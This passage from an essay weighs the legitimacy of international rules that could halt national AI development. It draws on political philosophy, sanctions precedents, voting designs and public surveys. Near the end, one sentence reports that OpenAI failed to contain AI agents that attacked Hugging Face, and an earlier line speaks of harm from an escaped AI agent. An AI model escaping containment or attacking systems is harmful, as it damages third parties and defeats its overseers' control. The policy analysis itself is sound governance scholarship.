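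Iraq is a useful precedent, although it was larger and better armed than most small states. The UN imposed sanctions in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and sent inspectors after the 1991 war. The inspectors destroyed large amounts of chemical weapons, but Iraq obstructed them for years. In December 1998 the United States and the United Kingdom bombed Iraq for four days. The MIRI draft cites the bombing as a precedent for Protective Actions.

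The inspectors had left Iraq just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. In 2003 the United States led an invasion, largely on the grounds that Iraq still had forbidden weapons. American investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. The states enforcing the ban were strong enough to punish Iraq, but they misjudged which weapons it still had. It would be at least as easy to misjudge whether a state had small clusters of chips.

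### A nuclear power that refuses

In 1994 the American government considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site. It expected the bombing to start a war that would kill huge numbers of people in South Korea, and negotiated instead. The Security Council imposed sanctions in 2006 and repeatedly tightened them, but North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests by 2017, and nobody attacked it. In 2024 Russia used its veto to end the work of the experts who monitored the sanctions.

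North Korea is poor and isolated. The same measures would be much weaker against the United States or China.

| Response | Small state without a chip industry | The United States or China |
|---|---|---|
| Public finding | Embarrassing, and may deter investors | Easy to dismiss, and either can block it under the MIRI draft |
| Loss of shared benefits | Serious if it depends on foreign models | Minor, since it has its own models |
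| Chip export limits | Effective within a few years | Limited for China, which makes some of its own chips, and weaker still for the United States, whose companies design most of them |
| Sanctions | Painful, but may take years | Very costly for the countries imposing them |
| Force | Possible, with a risk of wider war | Could lead to nuclear war |

If the United States or China broke the treaty, the other's most credible response would be to resume its own training, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists among the options. That threat would probably deter China more than the United States. The United States is in the lead, so it has a better chance of winning a renewed race and less to fear from starting one.

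## What would make such a rule legitimate?

The threat of sanctions or bombing may persuade a government to shut down a data centre, but it doesn't give anyone the right to demand the shutdown, just as a gun doesn't give a bank robber the right to demand money. Suppose an international AI agency orders an American company to stop a training run that the US government has approved. The company believes its system is safe, and it may be correct. Whether it should stop anyway depends on whether the agency has the right to give the order.

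In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish having the right to rule from being widely believed to have it, since an agency could have either without the other. If an agency is legitimate, a company has a reason to obey it that does not depend on whether a particular order is wise, much as someone who joins a club has a reason to follow its rules. Legitimacy also requires less than justice does, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions, and anyone who withheld support until an institution was perfectly just would probably never get one.

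### Agreement by states

On the simplest account, an institution is legitimate if and only if states created it by agreement under international law. This test is easy to apply and seems to protect weak countries from strong ones. The account is a moral claim, separate from the legal argument over whether a treaty can bind a state that never joined.

Buchanan and Keohane reject state consent as the test of legitimacy because many governments abuse their people and were never chosen by them. When such a government consents to a treaty, "there is no legitimacy to transfer". Requiring every state to consent would also give each tyranny a veto. They doubt that weak states need a veto for protection, since powerful states threaten them more by acting outside international institutions than by dominating those institutions from within. A small democracy may also have little real choice about joining.

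They keep a narrower version, in which an institution is presumably illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it, though a few of them may refuse. By this standard, a Chinese refusal would make an AI treaty harder to enforce but would not count against its legitimacy in the same way an American refusal would.

An American refusal would not settle whether the rule is legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a body set up to restrain unjust wars would hardly lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging one opposed it. Supporters of an AI treaty could say the same about a democracy running dangerous projects, but that assumes the projects are dangerous, which the American government disputes.

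### Control by the people affected

If AI could harm anyone, perhaps everyone should have a say in how to control it. A fully democratic agency would give each person an equal say in its decisions, just as citizens have an equal vote in a democracy.

Buchanan and Keohane think a world election is out of reach. It would need a free press in every country, protection for minorities, and a public that discussed the same problems together. Many of the states that would have to organise it are also undemocratic.

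The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal ask for something less ambitious but still democratic. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), they criticise the habit of judging AI governance mainly by whether it avoids bad outcomes. They argue that how people make the decisions matters too, and that political legitimacy requires a democratic minimum. They conclude that much existing global AI governance falls short of this minimum. On this view, a secret American–Chinese agreement that prevented a catastrophe would also fall short, because the people it governed would have had no part in it.

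Elected parliaments could make such a rule more legitimate by debating the treaty before it took effect and questioning their governments' votes afterwards. Citizens chosen by lottery could also help. In 2021 a Global Assembly on climate change brought together 100 people selected this way from around the world. Governments had no duty to follow its advice, and so small a group cannot give the world's population control over decisions, but such an assembly can show what people outside diplomacy think after hearing the evidence.

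### Doing better than the parties would alone

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz starts with the more general problem of how to justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He wrote that authority "removes the decision from one person to another", in a passage that Owens quotes in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*. An override rule likewise takes a decision away from a state or company.

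His answer, the service conception of authority, is that an authority is justified when it helps people act on the reasons they already have. The main test, the normal justification thesis, is whether they would follow those reasons better by obeying the authority than by judging for themselves. The authority should base its orders on the same reasons, and its orders then replace each person's own weighing of those reasons. For example, two neighbours gain nothing from taking a dispute to an arbitrator if each then reopens every point she has decided.

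Suppose a government is right 80% of the time about whether a model is dangerous, while an agency that sees test results from every country is right 90% of the time. The government will be right more often if it follows the agency. If it obeys only when it agrees, it acts on its own judgement in every case and is right only 80% of the time.

The test can give different results for different states and companies. The same agency might have authority over a country with no AI experts but not over one whose own institute is right 95% of the time. That would be awkward for an override rule, because the countries with the most dangerous projects probably have the best experts.

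One reply is that even an expert government cannot end a race by itself, so it may need a common rule to do what it already has reason to do. Another is that Raz counts every reason that applies to a party, including moral ones. The two AI leaders in the earlier example had no selfish reason to want a ban, but if they have a duty not to endanger foreigners, a rule that makes them respect that duty could pass Raz's test even though it costs them money.

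Raz adds that deciding some matters for oneself is more important than deciding them well. For example, even a matchmaker with an excellent record has no right to choose somebody's husband. A nation might similarly claim that governing itself badly is better than letting foreign experts govern it well. The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test for political authorities because a wise dictator could pass it.

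Other critics complain that the theory justifies too much power. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) answers one version of this complaint by arguing that Raz did limit an authority's jurisdiction, though reluctantly and equivocally. Those limits matter for AI because being good at judging whether a model can help build a virus does not give an agency authority over copyright or jobs.

The percentages in the example would also be hard to establish. A new agency would have no track record, so nobody could know that it was right 90% of the time. Its best early claim would be that it could stop a race, which states can judge from the treaty's terms. It could earn a wider role later if its findings proved correct.

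### Buchanan and Keohane's combined standard

Buchanan and Keohane combine consent by democracies with three tests of what an institution does. The right-hand column applies them to AI.

| Test | What it requires | How an AI agency could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | The institution does not persist in violating basic human rights | It passes whistleblowers' names to governments that imprison them |
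| Comparative benefit | It provides benefits people cannot otherwise get, and no practical alternative would do much better | It halts harmless projects while secret ones continue |
| Institutional integrity | Its conduct matches its own procedures and goals | It excuses companies from powerful member states |

An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these tests it passes and the better it passes them. It may still be legitimate if it fails one or two, provided the alternative is bad enough and it has the means and the will to improve. That exception could be important for AI, because an agency that might prevent a catastrophe could ask people to overlook many failings. It is also the exception an overseer would be most tempted to abuse, because it could exaggerate the danger to have less to explain.

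Outsiders need enough information to judge whether an institution is legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds this information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, so that the buyer can reasonably assume the worst. Journalists, campaign groups and researchers each learn part of what an institution is doing. Its officials can't predict when somebody will put the parts together, which gives them a reason to behave well.

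The comparison with a used car is weaker for AI because an agency would have good reason to conceal how a model had helped testers design a pathogen, so refusing to publish this would be poor evidence of wrongdoing. The agency could still publish its testing methods, its finding and how each member voted, and let a few independent reviewers see the rest.

Publishing information makes an organization accountable only if somebody has standards to judge it by and a way to penalize it. The World Bank has long been accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. In July 2026 the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought governments, campaigners and academics together in Geneva for two days (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). Such a forum could question an agency in public, but somebody else would need the power to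 dismiss the agency's head or cut its budget.

Buchanan and Keohane also want outsiders to be able to challenge whom the institution answers to and even what its goals are. This would suit an AI agency, because nobody knows today which dangers it should work on in ten years.

### When voters lose the decision

An override rule could stop a project that a country's voters had approved. The voters could not reverse that decision at the next election, and the officials who made it would never have asked for their votes. This is a serious loss of democratic control, even if the rule produces good results.

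But if the country goes ahead, its voters decide for people who have no vote there. In the earlier example of 100 countries, 99% of the loss from a disaster would fall on foreigners. A state that allows the project takes the decision away from those foreigners, much as an agency that stops it takes the decision away from the voters. Buchanan and Keohane argue that international institutions can help democracies act justly by correcting their tendency to ignore outsiders.

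This reply applies only to harm that crosses borders, so it gives other countries little right to overrule voters on, for example, whether a local hospital may use an AI system to read X-rays.

Future voters have no say either. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wrote in an open letter of 14 September that people now entering adulthood will inherit the consequences of decisions about AI "without having a say in them" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026). A treaty signed today would also bind them, but they could amend or leave it, whereas they could not recall a dangerous model that people had already downloaded.

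### One vote per state

Giving every country a vote in the agency would give more of the people at risk a say, but a very unequal one. India has about 1.45 billion people and Tuvalu about 10,000, so if each country had one vote, a person in Tuvalu would have about 145,000 times the voting weight of a person in India. The least populous two thirds of UN members contain about 8% of the world's people, and together they could pass a rule that needed a two-thirds majority.

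If votes were counted only by population, a few very large countries could impose limits on most states. A treaty could instead require two majorities, one of states and one of the population they represent, much as the EU does. This would also prevent small countries from imposing limits on most of the world's people.

A double majority, which counts both states and their populations, is fairer than one vote per state, but supporters should not call it democracy. Governments cast the votes in both counts, so neither measures what people want. Weighting votes by population, for example, would give the Chinese government the weight of 1.4 billion people who cannot vote it out.

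### Keeping the leaders ahead

Countries without frontier models may suspect that the rule is meant to stop them from developing any. Critics have made this kind of complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1968. The treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, all of which tested a weapon before 1967, and forbids other members to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and members kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five still have nuclear weapons, and India, which never joined, calls the treaty discriminatory.

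Buchanan and Keohane admit that a ban on human rights violations does not address the complaint that rich countries dominate an institution and take more than their share of its benefits. They offer no formula for fairness, because people disagree about what it requires.

Unlike the nuclear treaty, a limit on AI could bind everyone equally. The leaders would have to stop at the ceiling while others could catch up to it, so the gap might narrow. Whether it does depends largely on how the treaty treats models already above the ceiling. Suppose an American company has trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP when a treaty sets the limit at 10²⁵. If the company may keep selling that model while nobody else may build one, the treaty has given it a monopoly. The MIRI draft would stop American and Chinese developers along with everyone else, but it would let people keep using existing models and give a veto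 only to the American and Chinese governments.

Sharing the benefits would make the bargain fairer. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol created a fund through which richer countries pay for poorer ones to stop using ozone-damaging chemicals. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee. An AI treaty could create a similar fund to pay for poorer countries' access to permitted models in medicine and farming. Providing that access online would be safer than handing over the models' files, which a recipient could modify, but online access can be cut off. Countries might therefore want a guarantee that the provider could not withdraw it over an unrelated dispute.

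### Capture and tyranny

An overseer may also serve the companies or governments it is supposed to restrain. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Randall Stone showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. They also describe the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq, while under sanctions, sell $64.2 billion of oil to pay for food and other supplies. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's regime, and the UN's overseers did not follow their own accountability procedures.

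An AI agency would attract at least as much pressure, because a single decision could be worth billions to one company and its rivals. Independent funding, public voting records, and rules against staff moving straight from the agency to a developer would help, though none is foolproof. Leaving the decision to a national regulator wouldn't avoid the problem, since the company may have even more influence at home.

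The other fear is that the overseer becomes too strong. In 1795 the philosopher Immanuel Kant warned that a single world monarchy would end in a "soulless despotism". People can flee a bad government unless it rules everywhere. An AI agency would be much weaker than a world government, because it would have no army or power to tax and would need governments to carry out most of its orders.

That dependence on governments makes the agency slow, but it also protects against abuse, because national officials can refuse an outrageous order. Chips that enforce a ruleset by themselves, like those Aarne and Petrie examine, would remove that protection. Whoever controlled the rules could switch off a hospital's computers as easily as an illegal training run. The case for dividing up the signing keys and permanently guaranteeing small computations is therefore stronger than the case for the agency's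 other safeguards.

Doing nothing also carries a risk of tyranny. A company or state that secretly built a vastly superior AI system might gain more power over other people than an agency that could only forbid things. Which risk seems greater depends on how capable one expects such a system to be, and people disagree about that at least as much as they do about the agency.

### When experts disagree

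Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Global Issues reported. Jerry Kaplan of Stanford regards such fears as a misguided panic. A rule that halts development puts the first view into effect and makes people who hold the second bear the consequences.

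The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky considered how far expertise could justify international decisions in *The Legitimacy of International Governance* (1999), an article on environmental law. He expected environmental institutions to rely less on each state's consent as they took on harder problems, and so to need another basis for their authority. Expertise can provide part of that basis, since people have good reason to defer to chemists about the ozone layer. But it cannot settle questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable and who should pay to reduce it.

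Disagreements about probability and about values both matter for AI. Suppose, as before, that a halt is worthwhile above a 1% chance of danger. Two experts with the same values will give opposite advice if one puts the chance at 0.1% and the other at 10%. Two experts who agree on 1% may still disagree about whether a disaster would be 50 or 500 times as bad as a halt, and so about whether to halt.

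A panel could publish the range of its members' risk estimates and let accountable governments decide how much risk to accept. Governments would still have to choose between the estimates. Always acting on the highest would in effect let the most worried expert veto development, and always waiting for agreement would let the least worried veto safety measures. Governments could not stay neutral by letting a project continue, because that would also impose one side's judgement.

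The fairest response is probably to prefer reversible measures. A two-week pause delays the optimists, but they can still win the argument later. A permanent ban needs much broader agreement, and so does releasing a model that might cause a catastrophe.

In October 2025, Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson and others signed an open letter asking developers to stop pursuing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in", according to Fortune (2025). The signatories tried to separate the experts' role from the public's, and they put the burden of meeting both conditions on those who want to go ahead. But a fairly small group of unconvinced scientists could keep the halt in place for decades, which is a reason to define in advance how broad the consensus has to be.

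### Do companies have a better claim?

People who distrust an international agency should apply the same tests to the companies that now make the decisions. In *HRC63*, his speech opening a session of the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September, Türk (2026) complained that "a handful of men", whom he did not name, had almost unlimited power over AI. He asked the countries that host or supply AI companies to agree on red lines, with independent verification. In the open letter a week later, he wrote that no company should decide by itself "which risks the world must accept".

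Global Issues reported that Türk welcomed Amodei's proposal to pace AI development but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". He wanted the countries that host AI companies to require reports of serious incidents, verify what models can do and make companies check their effects on human rights. He said those countries had a particular responsibility, so he was partly criticizing governments that leave the companies alone.

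A company can claim the consent of customers who accepted its terms, but most people whom an escaped AI agent might harm never agreed to any. The company's shareholders, rather than the public, can vote on who runs it, so it is under even less democratic control than an agency that answers to elected governments.

The companies' best argument, which fits Raz's test, is that they know their systems better than anyone else. An outsider who has studied a model for two weeks may misunderstand a result that its makers could quickly explain. This is a good reason to hear the developer before any halt and to let its engineers challenge the evidence, but a weaker reason to let the developer decide. Knowing how a model works doesn't settle how much danger strangers should accept, and the company has a financial interest in the answer. OpenAI knew more than anyone else about the agents that attacked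 Hugging Face, and it still failed to contain them.

Many of the people with this knowledge do not think companies can manage alone. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, Fortune (2026) reported. Employees chose whether to sign, so the letter doesn't show what the average employee thinks. The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not say who should have the power to order a slowdown.

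Whether it is fair to hold a company to standards written for institutions that govern depends on whom its decisions affect. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that the standards depend on which communities have to accept an institution's authority and on the wider norms of the society around it. An AI company making an ordinary product needs no more right to rule than a bakery selling bread. It needs more authority when its decision exposes people on other continents to a catastrophe, because they have to live with its judgement whether or not they buy anything.

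The US government already limits what American AI companies can do. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns, Fortune reported. American voters have some control over those officials, but people in other countries have no more say in the US government's decisions than in OpenAI's.

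### What the public thinks

In March 2026 a group of AI leaders, Nobel laureates and former heads of government declared that people expect governments to regulate companies "so profit is not prioritised over public safety" (The Elders, 2026). Surveys broadly support that claim.

| Survey | Sample | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2024–25 | More than 48,000 people in 47 countries | Which kinds of AI regulation they expected | 76% international laws, 69% national regulation |
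| Ipsos, 2020 | Nearly 19,000 adults in 28 countries | How they felt about the use in war of weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention | 61% opposed, 21% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

The first survey is the most relevant to an international rule, but it is easy to support "international laws" when each person can imagine laws that suit them. The Ipsos question described the weapons but did not mention that an enemy might have them. The last result combines people who would accept superhuman AI one day with people who never would. The organisation that commissioned that survey also campaigns for restrictions.

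None of these questions was about whether a respondent's own country should obey a limit it had voted against. A better question would be, "If most countries voted to stop a type of AI that your government wanted to build, should your government stop?" Pollsters should then repeat it with a named rival among the countries voting.

Even if a large majority supported a rule, that would show only that people believe it is legitimate. Their belief matters in practice, because governments find it hard to keep an unpopular treaty. But Buchanan and Keohane distinguish between an institution having the right to rule and people believing that it does. An agency would have no right to imprison innocent engineers, however popular it was.

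### Three designs compared

The four accounts support different ways of making a rule. In the first design below, only willing states join, and any new limit needs each state's consent. In the second, members agree at the start that a majority may tighten the limit. In the third, the Security Council orders every country to apply the limit.

| Account | Treaty among willing states | Treaty a majority can tighten | Security Council order |
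|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement by states | Strong, since each member accepted the limit itself | Moderate, since members accepted the procedure but perhaps not the result | Weak, since most states agreed only to the UN Charter |
| Control by those affected | Moderate, since parliaments can debate each limit but people outside have no say | Moderate, since more of the countries at risk can vote but some voters lose | Weak, since fifteen governments decide and five have vetoes |
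| Better results than acting alone | Weak if a leading AI power stays out | Strong if the leaders join and the limits follow the technology | Strong against terrorists, weak against the permanent members |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Good on consent, doubtful on benefit | Potentially the best, if it treats poorer members fairly and explains its decisions | Doubtful on integrity, since the permanent members can exempt themselves |

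A treaty among willing states has the strongest claim to legitimacy, because its members consent to it, but it may achieve the least. That makes it a poor choice for a cap on AI training, which one leading state could defeat by not joining. It would be more acceptable for a rule against AI control of nuclear launches, where an agreement between even two nuclear powers would remove some of the danger.

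A treaty that a majority of its members can tighten has the best overall claim to limit frontier AI development, but only if the United States and China join. Without them, it would mostly restrain countries that cannot yet build such systems. The Security Council's claim is strongest for a narrow order against people no government wants to protect, such as terrorists using AI to make a virus. If it tried to ban frontier training while its permanent members continued their own, other countries could fairly say that the order gave those members a privilege.

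Safeguards can improve these results, but each works on a different weakness.

| Safeguard | What it improves | Where it helps most | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Consent, and Raz's test, because the agency has to judge well on fewer subjects | A treaty a majority can tighten, since members know what they can be outvoted on | New dangers may fall outside the rule |
| Published reasons | Democratic control and outsiders' ability to check integrity | Security Council orders, which governments often negotiate in private | Some evidence is too dangerous to publish |
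| Appeal | Protection of individual rights and accuracy | Any order against a named company or person | A halt may last longer than it should while the appeal continues |
| Expiry | Continuing consent, including by later voters | Security Council orders, which may otherwise have no end date | A dangerous project may simply wait |
| Shared benefits | Fairness, and what poorer countries gain from joining | Both kinds of treaty | Wider access can spread dangerous abilities |

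An expiry date matters most in the Security Council because of the veto. Any permanent member can keep an order with no end date in force by vetoing its repeal. If the order expires after two years, any permanent member can let it lapse by vetoing its renewal.
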